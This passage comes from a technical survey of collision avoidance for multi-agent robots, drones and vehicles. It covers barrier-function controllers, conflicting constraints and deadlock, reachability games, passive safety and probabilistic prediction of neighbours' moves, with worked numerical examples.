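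*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* describes a similar arrangement, in which a learned policy sets intermediate goals. For each neighbour, the controller adds a variable μ, equal to the squared distance minus the square of the required distance. It then removes any part of the desired action that would break this equality. μ can shrink only at a rate that falls to zero as μ does, so it has the same function as h. The controller calculates the result with a single formula instead of solving an optimization problem at every step, which cut the estimated training time from 137 hours to about 9.

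The proof of joint safety relies on the symmetry of the constraints in each pair, and each agent fully compensates for its neighbours' observed motion. Symmetry also affects the required distance, which includes room for braking:

r + d₀ + v² / (2a).

Here r is the distance at which the agents would touch, d₀ is a fixed margin, v is the closing speed and a is the available deceleration. For two agents, a is twice what one agent can achieve, so the formula relies on both braking. If each can brake at 1 m/s² and they close at 2 m/s, the formula allows 1 metre for braking. If only one brakes, they need 2 metres.

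The proof also assumes that agents observe their neighbours' positions and velocities. But the required distance depends on the closing speed, so its rate of change also depends on the neighbours' current accelerations, which the assumption does not cover.

In six simulated tasks, between 98.6% and 99.9% of agents stayed safe for an entire run, and between 65% and 99% also reached their goals. Without the learned intermediate goals, the same controller kept at least 96.9% of agents safe, but in one drone task only 43% reached their goals, compared with 94% for the complete method. Policies trained with three agents kept nearly 100% of agents safe in tests with up to 21 agents or obstacles.

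The safety rate was lowest in a task with car-like steering, where about one agent in 70 violated a constraint during a run. The paper attributes the remaining violations to discrete time steps, errors in estimating neighbours' states, and situations with more active constraints than the agent can satisfy. Violations also occur because each agent considers only the three nearest agents or obstacles, so a fourth can come close before the controller responds to it.

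## Conflicting constraints and deadlock

Many of the violations under decentralized barrier-function controllers occurred when an agent had several neighbours and no action satisfied all its constraints. This can happen even if each pair of agents could easily stay safe on its own.

### Three robots in a line

Suppose robot A stands between robots B and C on a straight line, 1.5 metres from each. The minimum distance is 1 metre and γ is 1 per second. B and C both drive towards A at 1 m/s and don't react to it. A could satisfy the barrier condition for either robot alone by moving away from it at 0.58 m/s, but to satisfy both conditions it would have to move left and right at once. A higher top speed would not help, and neither would a step sideways, because the condition constrains only motion along the line between two robots.

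If all three robots shared the avoidance equally and could change velocity instantly, they could satisfy every constraint by standing still. But robots that control their acceleration can face conflicting constraints even when all of them cooperate. *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers* demonstrates this with two agents passing on either side of a stationary third.

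In a similar case, suppose B and C are 2 metres from A and approach it at 0.7 m/s, with l₁ = 2 and l₀ = 1 in the condition on acceleration. Each pair must then accelerate apart at a combined 0.4 m/s², so each robot's share is 0.2 m/s². A cannot accelerate away from both neighbours. B and C each brake at their share of about 0.2 m/s², which is only half of what is necessary. In the paper's simulation, the agents collided.

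A central controller would make B and C brake harder. The paper proves that such a controller always has a solution for agents of this kind. If every agent's acceleration is −l₁ times its velocity, the left side of the condition becomes 2‖v‖² + l₀h for each pair, which is nonnegative whenever h is nonnegative. So if the robots' brakes are strong enough, the conflict comes from dividing the constraints between them.

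### Groups that no controller can save

With weaker brakes, a group of agents can be unable to keep a safe distance even when any two of them could do so alone. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, give an example with simulated air taxis, which turn slowly and cannot fly below 30 m/s. They first compute the set of all states from which two taxis can stay far enough apart if both manoeuvre as well as possible. When two taxis start near the edge of this set, their safety filters keep them apart. When a third taxi joins, each of the three pairs still starts inside the set, but the taxis come too close even though they manoeuvre to avoid one another.

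Control engineers call such a state a "leaky corner". Finding these corners exactly would require a computation for the whole group. The relative state of two taxis has five variables, and the computation for a pair took less than an hour on a graphics processor. The relative state of three taxis has nine variables, so a grid with 50 values per variable would have about 6 million times as many points.

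### Why conflicts become more common in crowds

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance*, explain conflicts with a theorem about linear inequalities. A set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some choice of non-negative multipliers, one for each inequality, makes them add up to a false inequality. In the first example, A's rightward velocity v must satisfy −v ≤ −0.58 and v ≤ −0.58. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −1.16, which is false.

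A group of n drones has n(n − 1)/2 pairwise constraints but only 3n control variables. With 150 drones, there are 11,175 constraints and 450 variables, so many combinations of the constraints cancel out the variables and leave statements that don't contain them. These statements can all be true, as they are for the central controller above.

The simulations provide more direct evidence. Two groups of drones flew towards each other, and the two drones in each pair shared responsibility for avoiding a collision equally. The average drone had no permitted action in 65 control steps of its flight when there were 50 drones in total, and in 215 when there were 150.

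Zhong and colleagues add a constraint that steers each drone towards positions where all its neighbours lie in roughly the same direction, so that it can move away from all of them at once. In the test with 150 drones, this reduced the number of steps without a permitted action to 164. The proportion of drones that arrived without a collision rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, so about seven drones still failed to do so. The controller has to treat the new constraint as a preference, because a drone in the middle of a swarm has neighbours on all sides and cannot satisfy it.

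### What a controller can do when no action is permitted

The simplest response to conflicting constraints is to choose the action that violates them least. This does not guarantee safety, and it led to the large violations in the tests with five agents.

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collision-Free Multirobot Systems*, relax the constraints without losing the guarantee. Their controller may multiply the permitted rate of decrease of h by a factor of 1 or more. The limit is still zero when h is zero, so h cannot become negative. In the first example, a factor of 2.4 raises the permitted approach speed from 0.42 to 1 m/s, which allows A to stand still. But as B and C come closer, the necessary factor grows without bound, and at the minimum distance no factor is large enough. Relaxation can therefore correct overly cautious constraints, but it can't resolve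 a conflict in which both neighbours keep approaching.

Braking can also preserve the guarantee. Wang and colleagues design a barrier function that keeps two agents far enough apart to stop safely if both brake as hard as they can. An agent switches to full braking whenever it has no permitted action. *Collision Avoidance and Liveness* points out that this works only if all agents brake at the same time. In the second example, only robot A has no permitted action, and it is already standing still. B and C have permitted actions, so they never switch to full braking.

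The paper suggests that each agent could also check whether its neighbours have a permitted action, and brake if one of them has none. An agent can do this without messages because it doesn't need to know where its neighbours want to go, but it must be able to observe its neighbours' neighbours. The agents also need a rule for when to start moving again. If they restart as soon as every agent has a permitted action, they may move in jerks, and if they first wait until all have stopped, they lose time. Air taxis in winged flight cannot use this method.

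Engineers can instead plan for conflicts in advance. *Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions* (2025) calculates how much acceleration a robot can count on when it avoids several obstacles at once. If it must accelerate in two perpendicular directions, it can achieve only 71% of its maximum in each, and if the directions are 120° apart, only 50%. A robot that assumes this reduced value for every obstacle starts to avoid each one earlier and always has an action that satisfies all constraints. For neighbours on opposite sides, the value is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

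A controller can also rank its neighbours and respond only to the most urgent one. This always leaves it with a single constraint, but the safety guarantee then covers only the agent and that neighbour.

### Learning to avoid crowded situations

Choi and colleagues combine such a ranking with a policy trained to prevent conflicts. Their theory uses a conflict range, the distance beyond which an agent can avoid a neighbour even if the neighbour behaves in the worst possible way. For small drones with a safety distance of 0.5 metres, the conflict range is 1 metre.

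An agent faces no conflict if at most one neighbour is within this range and the two can still avoid each other. The agent can then coordinate with that neighbour, and all the others can stay clear of the agent whatever it does. This holds only for that agent, since the others may still obstruct one another.

During training, the policy therefore receives a penalty when two or more neighbours are within the conflict range and approaching, but not when only one is. The safety filter is off for the first half of training. It then starts with a safety distance of zero, which gradually rises to the full value, so that the policy can explore before the filter restricts it.

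In operation, each agent's filter finds its most urgent neighbour, the one with the lowest barrier value. If two agents are each other's most urgent neighbour, both calculate the smallest joint correction to their proposed actions, and each carries out its own part. Each therefore needs to know the other's proposed action. The learned policy also uses the neighbours' goals, which the agents share. The method thus relies on more information than an agent can observe. A second version of the filter assumes worst-case behaviour from an uncooperative neighbour and doesn't need that neighbour's proposed action.

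Simulations compared three methods over 25 runs each, using eight drones that started and finished in parallel lines in random order. With the layered method, the drones always reached their goals and never came too close to each other. They were too close in 9.1% of the recorded data with a purely learned method and in 8.8% with a conventional barrier function. All three methods had trained or tested almost perfectly with four drones, so the differences between them resulted from the larger group.

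In a hardware test, three small drones had to pass through two shared waypoints before landing. They took 12.95 seconds with the layered method. With a policy trained without the filter but flown with it, they took 25.29 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from an occupied waypoint and it had to come back for a second attempt. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, so the test did not involve onboard sensing, and one laptop ran all three policies.

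The task in the air taxi simulations was much harder. Either eight taxis merged into one corridor, or 16 taxis flew along two crossing corridors. The table compares the full method with two policies, one trained without any safety measures and one trained with the filter but without the penalty.

| Training | Merging: travel time | Merging: time points too close | Crossing: travel time | Crossing: time points too close |
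|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Filter only | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

The full method cut travel times by a third in both the merging and crossing scenarios. It made merging safer, but at the crossing it was no safer than the policy trained without safety measures. Training with the filter alone more than doubled the near-collisions there. The remaining near-collisions are consistent with the stated safety guarantee, which covers only pairs of agents.

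### Auctioning responsibility

Giving each agent fewer constraints also reduces conflicts. If three agents are close together and each avoids both others, every agent has two constraints. If agent 1 avoids only agent 2, agent 2 avoids only agent 3, and agent 3 avoids only agent 1, each has one constraint, and every pair still includes an agent responsible for avoiding the other.

*Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2025) uses an auction to decide which agent in a pair must enforce their collision-avoidance constraint. For each neighbour on a possible collision course, an agent calculates the smallest change to its desired acceleration that would satisfy the constraint. It bids the square of this change, or infinity if the corrected acceleration would exceed its maximum. The lower bidder becomes responsible for the pair,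 unless it already has its maximum number of responsibilities. If neither agent can satisfy the constraint alone, both enforce it temporarily.

The agents must send one another their bids for all active pairs in their neighbourhood and agree on the outcome. They could not work out the bids by observation instead, because a bid depends on the agent's desired acceleration. To calculate a neighbour's bid, an agent would have to know the neighbour's target and how the neighbour steers towards it.

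Making one agent responsible for each pair is not enough to guarantee safety, because the constraint depends on both agents' accelerations. In the earlier example of three robots in a line, A might become responsible for avoiding B, and C for avoiding A. A then accelerates away from B and towards C at 0.4 m/s². If C assumes that A's acceleration is zero, it brakes at 0.4 m/s² when it needs to brake at 0.8 m/s². Making B and C responsible for avoiding A would have worked, but the auction doesn't necessarily choose that allocation.

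Autenrieb and Spiller simulate 3, 8 and 20 agents in a 6 by 6 metre square and report that the agents stayed safe. They give no violation counts and do not compare their method with the same filter without the auction, so it is hard to tell how much the auction contributes.

### Two robots at a doorway

Agents can get stuck even when their constraints have a solution. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, describe deadlock under barrier functions as an equilibrium of forces, in which each robot's pull towards its goal and the push from its constraints cancel out. For example, when two robots meet head-on at their minimum distance, the constraint blocks each robot's motion straight towards its goal, so both stop. Grover and colleagues prove that deadlocks lie on the boundary of the safe set. *The Before, During and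 After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) concludes that robots stop there because any further progress would break a constraint.

When identical robots run the same deterministic program, some situations lead to deadlock or collision whatever the program is. Suppose two such robots face each other at equal distances from a doorway that only one can pass at a time. Each sees the mirror image of what the other sees, and a deterministic program always chooses the same action after the same observations, so they choose mirror-image actions. Their new positions are again mirror images, and so are their positions after every later step. One robot going first would break this symmetry, so either both enter and crash or neither gets through.

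More intelligence or a longer memory would not help, since the argument applies to every deterministic program. The robots can escape the deadlock only if something distinguishes them.

### Priority, convention and chance

Engineers can give each robot a rank in advance and program the lower-ranked one to wait. This resolves every tie, but each robot must recognize the other and have its rank stored, so it doesn't work between robots that have no prior information about each other.

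Instead of a rank, the robots can follow a convention based on something both can observe. In *LiveNet* (2024), each robot projects both robots' paths forward at their current speeds and calculates which would reach the crossing point first. That robot goes first and the other yields. If the arrival times are almost equal, measurement errors may lead each robot to conclude that it is first.

*Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) instead changes the two robots' speeds as little as possible so that they differ by a certain factor. If both approach at 1 m/s and the factor is 2, the new speeds are 1.2 and 0.6 m/s. However, making either robot the faster one takes an equally small change, so a perfect tie needs another rule. A related method, *LIVEPOINT* (2025), is proven to have a unique solution only when the robots' velocities differ.

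"Keep left" lets two robots pass in a wide corridor because both can obey it at once, but it doesn't help at a doorway, where a rule has to select one robot to go first. The rule could select the robot on the north side, for example, but both robots would need a compass to apply it. *Deconfliction of Motion Paths with Traffic Inspired Rules* combines traffic rules with barrier functions, but according to *Collision Avoidance and Liveness*, its agents communicate to settle the passing direction.

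Chance works without ranks or a compass. Suppose each robot enters with probability p at every step, independently of the other. Exactly one enters with probability 2p(1 − p), which is a success. Both enter with probability p², which is a crash. Otherwise they try again. The chance that a crash comes before a success is

p² / (p² + 2p(1 − p)) = p / (2 − p).

With p = 0.1, the risk is about 5%, and the robots wait 5.3 steps on average until at least one enters. With p = 0.01, the risk falls to 0.5%, but the average wait rises to 50 steps. For small p, reducing the risk tenfold makes the average wait about ten times as long.

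The robots can avoid this trade-off if entering is reversible. Each moves forward a little with probability p, then checks whether the other has moved. If both have, they retreat and try again, so a failed attempt loses only time. They can then use p = 0.5, with which half of all attempts succeed. A safety filter has to ensure that they detect each other and stop before they touch.

The robots' random choices must also be independent. If both programs start their random number generators with the same seed, the robots make identical choices, which restores the symmetry. If only one robot randomizes while the other always enters at once, they crash on the first step with probability p, unless the attempt is reversible.

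### How often barrier-function controllers get stuck

Agents can also block one another from irregular positions. In *Collision Avoidance and Liveness*, this happened in a few of the random trials under both full responsibility and half shares, but never under central control. Agents with half shares sometimes took very long even when they all arrived, with the slowest such trial lasting 85 seconds, compared with 22 under central control.

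A fifth policy, CCS2, suggests that running out of permitted actions was not the only reason the decentralized agents got stuck. Under CCS2, each agent calculates accelerations for the entire group and carries out its own, which ensures that a solution always exists. Four trials still ended in deadlock, and h fell to −1.35 in the worst trial. The agents don't know one another's preferred accelerations and assume they are zero, so each solves a slightly different problem and their solutions may not be compatible. The predictor-corrector, which had no deadlocks, compensates for this by correcting its calculations at every step.

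A follow-up paper, *Multiagent Systems With CBF-Based Controllers* (2023), connects the difference to stability. Engineers usually want a system to return to its equilibrium after a disturbance, but when the equilibrium is a deadlock, returning to it keeps the agents stuck. If the equilibrium is unstable, a small disturbance, such as a measurement error, grows until the agents slip past each other. Two perfectly symmetric robots at a doorway would stay stuck even at an unstable equilibrium until such a disturbance occurred.

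## Staying safe whatever the other agents do

Reciprocal methods, contracts and rules of priority all rely on the other agents to cooperate. An agent that knows nothing about its neighbours' policies can instead prepare for the worst they could do. This requires no prior agreement, but the agent must know its neighbours' physical limits, such as how fast they can drive, brake and turn.

### When a collision is already certain

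*Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines an inevitable collision state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. The definition accounts for how both the robot and the obstacles can move. A vehicle with speed v and deceleration a needs v²/(2a) of distance to stop, so doubling its speed quadruples the distance from a wall at which a crash becomes unavoidable.

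A collision can be unavoidable for two agents together even when each could avoid one on its own. Suppose two cars approach head-on in a single narrow lane, 15 metres apart. Both drive at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so each needs 2 seconds and 10 metres to stop. Either car could stop 5 metres short of a wall 15 metres away, but together they need 20 metres. Even if both brake immediately, they collide after 1 second, each still moving at 5 m/s.

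With a gap of 25 metres, the outcome depends on both drivers. If both brake, they stop 5 metres apart. If only car A brakes, car B hits it after about 1.6 seconds, while A is still rolling at about 2 m/s. So A can't tell from positions and speeds alone whether it is safe. If B might never brake, no gap is long enough, unless A can leave the lane or reverse as fast as B drives.

### Treating the other agent as an opponent

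Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for calculating the states from which another agent could force a collision. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* as a game in which one player steers away from the unsafe states and the other steers towards them. A drone that can escape a pursuer can also escape a careless drone with the same physical limits, so the other agent doesn't have to be hostile for the method to apply.

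The state x usually contains the relative position of the two agents, along with their headings or speeds. The function f(x, a, b) gives the rate at which x changes when the agent takes action a and its opponent takes action b. A margin g(x), such as the distance between the agents minus the minimum distance, is zero or negative exactly when the state is unsafe. The value function V(t, x) is the margin at the end of the game if both play as well as possible from state x. Time t starts at a negative value and ends at 0. V satisfies

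∂V/∂t + maxₐ min_b ∇V · f(x, a, b) = 0, with V(0, x) = g(x).

The gradient ∇V describes how V changes with each state variable, so ∇V · f is the rate at which motion changes the margin. The agent chooses a to maximize this rate, and the opponent chooses b to minimize it. The opponent can respond to the agent's action at the same instant, an advantage that real agents don't have. The result therefore holds even if the other agent always happens to make the most dangerous choice.

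The equation can be solved by hand in a simple case. Suppose A can retreat along a line at up to 1 m/s, B can approach at up to 3 m/s, and the minimum distance is 1 metre. The margin at distance d is g = d − 1, and B can reduce it by 2 metres per second even if A retreats at full speed. The solution is V = d − 1 − 2|t|, where |t| is the time remaining. With 5 seconds remaining, B can force a violation from any distance up to 11 metres.

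This version of the equation uses only the margin at the end of the game. If A were faster than B, a present collision would count as safe, because A could get clear of B before the game ended. For collision avoidance, engineers use a similar equation in which a state that is lost at any time stays lost. Like the computation for a central shield, this one works backwards from the unsafe states, but the other agent now plays on the side of the environment.

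The safety filter looks up V for the current state. While V is positive, the agent may do whatever it likes. When V reaches zero, the filter takes over and applies the action

a* = arg maxₐ min_b ∇V · f(x, a, b),

which keeps the agent safe from this opponent. Shih, Rai and El Ghaoui, in *Learning-based Initialization Strategy for Safety of Multi-Vehicle Systems*, call such a filter least restrictive, because it leaves the agent free everywhere except at the boundary. They also point out a drawback: the filter doesn't consider how the agent's present action will affect the vehicles' later positions, so it may let the agent drive into a crowd that a planner would have avoided.

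The guarantee depends on the modelled limits. If B can accelerate or turn faster than the model allows, it may be able to force a collision from a state that the filter classifies as safe.

### Why the method covers only a few agents

Engineers usually solve the equation on a grid of states. With 101 points per variable, a grid for three variables has about a million points, and each further variable multiplies this number by 101. Chen, Shih and Tomlin (2016), in *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming*, needed three variables for two vehicles at constant speed, and the computation took about a minute on a laptop. A third vehicle adds three variables, so if the time grows in proportion to the number of points, a one-minute computation would become one of about two years.

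Newer methods avoid the full grid by approximating the value function. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) uses random sampling for a game with 15 vehicles and 45 variables, where a grid would need about 10⁹⁰ cells. The approximate solution satisfied the equation with an error below 0.01, but a small error does not prove that V has the right sign in every state.

In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trains neural networks for robots with up to 13 state variables. In most of his methods, the network learns only how much to subtract from the geometric distance to an obstacle to account for the robot's dynamics. Since this correction cannot be negative, no network error can make the inside of a detected obstacle look safe, but the network can still underestimate braking distance. In simulations and tests with real robots, these methods avoided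 collisions better than geometric and hand-designed ones, particularly around moving obstacles.

An agent could also solve the game separately for each neighbour, but the escape actions can conflict, just as pairwise barrier constraints can.

Chen and colleagues simulated three vehicles that each avoided the neighbour most dangerous to it. Vehicles 1 and 3 avoided each other and vehicle 2 avoided vehicle 1, so vehicles 2 and 3 were not avoiding each other. When those two came close, they began to do so, and vehicles 1 and 3 drifted together again. The vehicles kept alternating in this way until they entered each other's danger zones.

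The remedy was for each vehicle to avoid only the next one in a circle, as in the three-agent example for the auction method. One responsible vehicle per pair is enough here, because its avoidance action works whatever the other vehicle does. That vehicle must remain responsible until the conflict is over, because while vehicle 1 avoids vehicle 2, the pair may enter a state from which vehicle 2 could no longer avoid vehicle 1.

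Chen and colleagues prove that three vehicles stay safe under this rule if each starts in a state from which it can escape the one it has to avoid. The proof does not extend to four vehicles, because they form six pairs and each vehicle can take responsibility for only one. In 200 random simulations for each group size from three to eight, the coordinated vehicles did much better than the uncoordinated ones.

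*Reachability-based Safe Planning for Multi-Vehicle Systems with Multiple Targets* (Shih and El Ghaoui, 2021) extends the guarantee to any number of vehicles by grouping them into clusters and applying a method for small groups within each cluster. But the vehicles now have to follow a common strategy, so the method loses the main advantage of worst-case planning and doesn't guarantee safety for an agent among several others that don't share its strategy.

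### Being at rest when a collision happens

According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, an agent among moving obstacles cannot in general ensure that it stays safe forever. It can often keep a weaker guarantee called passive safety, which means that others may still hit it, but only when it is already at rest.

Suppose car B in the narrow lane never brakes and never exceeds 10 m/s. Car A needs 2 seconds and 10 metres to stop, and B covers at most 20 metres in that time. If A starts braking when the gap is 30 metres or more, it will have stopped by the time B reaches it.

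The same calculation links A's speed to how far it can see. At speed v, A needs v²/10 metres to stop, and B covers 2v metres in that time. If A can see only 12.5 metres ahead, perhaps because of a bend, it may drive at no more than 5 m/s, since a car could appear at the edge of its view at any moment. Fraichard says research continues on how a vehicle's perception relates to the level of safety it can achieve.

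Passive safety does not prevent harm. B still hits A at 10 m/s, and a car stopped on a level crossing is passively safe even as a train approaches. A stricter rule could require A to stop early enough for B to react. If B starts braking only once A has stopped, B needs another 10 metres to stop, so A would have to start braking at a gap of 40 metres.

To stay passively safe while moving, an agent can always keep a fallback manoeuvre available. At each step, its planner does the following:

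1. Plan the next action towards the goal, followed by a fallback such as braking to a stop.
2. Check that the agent could complete this fallback whatever the others do in the meantime.
3. If the check succeeds, carry out the action. Otherwise, carry out the next part of the previous fallback.

An agent that starts with a valid fallback always has one, because it gives up the old fallback only after finding a new one. This holds even if the planner sometimes fails to find a new plan, for example because the onboard computer runs out of time.

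### Territories that move with the agents

An agent can complete its fallback without being hit if the others stay out of the space it needs. Studt and Schildbach's circular stopping regions reserve this space. They work like the fixed territories of the nine-cell grid, except that they move with the agents.

In the simulations, agents with a radius of 0.2 metres move at up to 3 m/s and can brake at 3.5 m/s². Each region is centred on the agent and must be large enough to cover the distance the agent travels in the next 0.1-second step, its braking distance and its own radius. At full speed, the region's radius is about 1.8 metres, so two agents at full speed must keep their centres about 3.6 metres apart, although they would touch only at 0.4 metres. An agent at rest needs a region with a radius of less than 0.25 metres.

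After each step, every agent calculates a new region from its new state. It adopts this region if it doesn't overlap any other agent's new or previous region, and otherwise keeps its previous one. Two regions that don't overlap at the start therefore never overlap later. If both agents keep their previous regions, nothing has changed. If only one adopts a new region, that region has passed the check against the other's previous one. If both do, their new regions have passed the check against each other.

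A further condition is that, at every point along an agent's planned fallback manoeuvre, the rest of the manoeuvre must lie inside the region the agent would calculate at that point. Otherwise, the agent could adopt a new region that no longer contained the fallback it was relying on.

The proof assumes that every agent follows this rule, observes all current states exactly and remembers the previous regions. The agents don't have to know one another's goals or plans, and they may differ in size and dynamics. But the planner does not guarantee safety whatever the other agents do, because a car whose driver doesn't know the rule can drive into another agent's region.

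A newcomer hasn't seen the other agents' previous regions. If the regions it calculates for two agents overlap, at least one of those agents must have kept an earlier region that the newcomer can't reconstruct. The newcomer then assumes a larger circle around each of the two agents, with a radius of twice the maximum region radius minus the agent's own radius, which would be about 3.4 metres in the simulations. If it can't find a free region for itself, it has to wait.

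Studt and Schildbach report no collisions in simulations of groups of 5, 10 and 20 agents, a narrow passage between two obstacles, and a group that three agents joined and one left. In the narrow passage, agents sometimes had to keep their previous regions, but only briefly, and all of them got through. The simulations used exact measurements and simple dynamics, and did not include other planners for comparison. The proof also does not rule out an agent stopping permanently in a safe place if others keep blocking its way.

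### What short-range messages add

Agents that can exchange plans don't need to reserve the whole space around them. *R3R* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) presents a method that guarantees safety for unlimited time using only short-range radio. Each agent commits to a trajectory that ends in a fallback it can continue forever. For a vehicle that cannot stop, such as a fixed-wing aircraft, the fallback can be a circle in free airspace.

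Every committed trajectory must stay within a planning radius R of the point where it began. Before an agent commits to a new one, it receives the trajectories of all agents within radio range and checks its own against them. The radio must therefore reach every agent with which it could collide, which requires a range of

R_comm = 3R + δ,

where δ is the minimum distance. One R covers how far the agent itself may travel from its starting point. Another covers how far the other agent's trajectory may extend from its own starting point. The third is necessary because the other agent may already have moved up to R away from that point. With a range of 16 units and a minimum distance of 0.5, each agent may plan up to about 5.2 units ahead.

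The planning areas of two agents may overlap as long as their trajectories never bring them too close together. One drone can pass through a place that another will reach later. It could not do this safely if it knew only the other drone's current position.

Vielmetti and colleagues simulated up to 128 vehicles that moved at constant speed, with five runs per scenario. No run violated the minimum distance. All vehicles reached their goals except in the scenario with 128 vehicles, where 97% did and a deadlock stopped the rest. In a separate comparison in open space, a conventional planner with 16 vehicles had a safety rate of 75% with a radio range of 10 units and 37.5% with a range of 2. It often detected other vehicles too late to manoeuvre safely.

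The proof of *R3R* assumes that messages arrive instantly and that two agents within range never commit to new trajectories at the same moment. If they did, each could check its new trajectory against the other's old one, and the two new trajectories could collide. An agent without a compatible radio would be just as dangerous, because the others would not know its trajectory.

### Excessive caution

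Althoff, Althoff and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that worst-case planning is impractical in crowds, because the set of possible inevitable collision states is often so large that the robot has to stop and wait in too many situations.

On a two-way road, any oncoming car could swerve across the centre line, so a passively safe car would have to be stopped or nearly stopped whenever one passed at speed. Two drivers who both followed this rule would nearly stop every time they met. Caution can also keep agents from their goals in open space. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues with eight uncoordinated vehicles, two vehicles alternated between avoiding each other and turning back towards their targets, and ended up moving farther away from those targets.

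Some of this caution comes from crude calculations. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that most approximations of inevitable collision states either are too conservative or fail to provide proper guarantees. A circular region, for instance, reserves as much space behind a moving agent as in front of it. A more precise calculation could free some of this space, but the agent would still have to leave room for an oncoming car that is able to swerve.

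Another argument for worst-case methods is that a least restrictive filter intervenes only when a collision could otherwise become unavoidable. This may be rare for drones in open airspace, but cars in dense traffic are most of the time close to the point where the filter must intervene.

A more effective reply is to limit what the opponent may do in the game. If car A can assume that B will brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, B needs at most 20 metres to stop, and a gap of 30 metres prevents the collision. Without this assumption, the same gap ensures only that A is at rest when B hits it. Safety rules for automated driving make similar bounded assumptions about other drivers. Althoff and colleagues instead let the robot accept a certain estimated probability of collision, and they account for the fact that others may react to the robot.

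Both replies make the guarantee depend on how other agents behave, so they lose part of the worst-case approach's appeal. This is hard to avoid on a two-way road, where a car can hardly move without assuming that oncoming drivers will stay in their lane.

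## Predicting agents whose policies are unknown

Worst-case planning is cautious because it treats a neighbour's most dangerous move as seriously as its usual ones. An agent can act more freely if it watches its neighbours and estimates how likely each of their moves is, but it then accepts some probability of a collision, and its safety depends on how accurate its estimates are.

Before each move, a rover using Zhu and colleagues' algorithm estimates the reward of the ground around it and predicts where the other rovers will go. It then excludes any action that fails either an individual or a joint safety test.

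### Estimating the ground from a few measurements

A rover can measure altitude only where it has been. It predicts the altitude elsewhere with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from a few measured values. The model gives every place a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near earlier measurements and larger far from them.

Suppose altitudes average 0 and typically vary by 1, and a rover has measured an altitude of 1 at its own position. If the influence of a measurement fades over about 2 metres, the estimated altitude one metre away is 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.47. Four metres away, the estimate is 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.99, so the measurement hardly helps there.

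For the individual test, the rover uses the pessimistic value μ − βσ, where a larger β means more caution. An action passes if the expected pessimistic value at its destination is at least h, which is −0.5 in the rover experiment. With β = 1, the ground one metre away has a value of 0.41 and passes, while the ground four metres away is below −0.8 and fails. The rover must also be able to return from the destination to ground that has already passed the test, so it extends its safe area outwards from where it started.

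### Predicting the other rovers' moves

The algorithm assumes that all rovers have the same reward function, so a rover can use its own estimate of the ground to predict what attracts the others. For each action a in state s, the algorithm calculates a value Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect after taking that action, with later rewards counting less. It then assumes that every neighbour follows a mixture of two common policies.

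Under the first, the Boltzmann policy, an agent picks action a with probability

P(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/T),

where the sum covers all its actions and T is a positive number called the temperature. If a neighbour's four moves have the values 2, 1, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. At a temperature of 0.25, the neighbour takes the best move 96% of the time. At a very high temperature, all four moves are about equally likely.

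The second, optimistic policy applies the same formula to the upper end of each value's confidence interval, so it favours places whose reward is still uncertain. The neighbour follows the optimistic policy with some probability and the Boltzmann policy otherwise.

The rover estimates this probability and the temperatures of the two policies by choosing the values that make the neighbour's past moves most probable.

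Since the values of the moves are also uncertain, the algorithm deliberately overestimates the probability of each move. In the Boltzmann part, when estimating each move's probability, it lowers the values of all the other moves to the bottom of their confidence intervals. If the bottom of each interval is 0.5 below the mean, the probability of the best move in the example rises from 53% to 65%, and that of each second-best move from 20% to 29%.

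### Allowing or rejecting an action

From these increased probabilities, the rover calculates a lower bound on the probability that the group stays out of U in the next step:

lc(s, a) = ∫ f(s′ | s, a) · (1 − P⁺(U | s′)) ds′.

Here f is the probability density of the rover's own next state s′, and P⁺(U | s′) is an overestimate of the probability that the others' moves then put the group in U. An action passes the joint test if lc is at least c. Zhu and colleagues set c to 0.7 in both experiments.

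Suppose the rovers in the example move exactly as intended and no others are nearby. If the rover moves to the destination of its neighbour's best move, lc is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35, so the action fails. If it moves to the destination of a second-best move, lc is 0.71 and the action passes, although the neighbour has an estimated 20% chance of going there.

The rover takes the action that best serves its objective among those that pass both tests. If no action passes both, it takes the action with the highest lc and ignores the individual test. For example, driving north might have an lc of 0.65 and cross safe ground, while driving south has an lc of 0.68 and leads into a crater. Both actions fail the joint test, so the rover drives into the crater. The highest lc may be far below 0.7, so c does not guarantee minimum safety even for a single step.

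### The rover and quadcopter tests

In the Mars simulation, the 19 other rovers learned the values of their actions from experience. They usually took the action they estimated to be best and sometimes a random one. Zhu and colleagues ran each experiment 10 times, with 20 episodes of 50 steps per run.

In the first experiment, which rewarded altitude, Zhu and colleagues compared their algorithm with three other learning agents. The first assumed that all other rovers moved at random. The second received penalties for unsafe states and estimated the other rovers' policies on a coarser version of the map. The third received the same kind of penalties and used the states of all rovers as input.

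The new algorithm was clearly safer than all three and collected more reward. The two agents with penalties were safer than the one without, but the penalties interfered with learning where the reward was. The agent that expected random moves avoided many routes unnecessarily.

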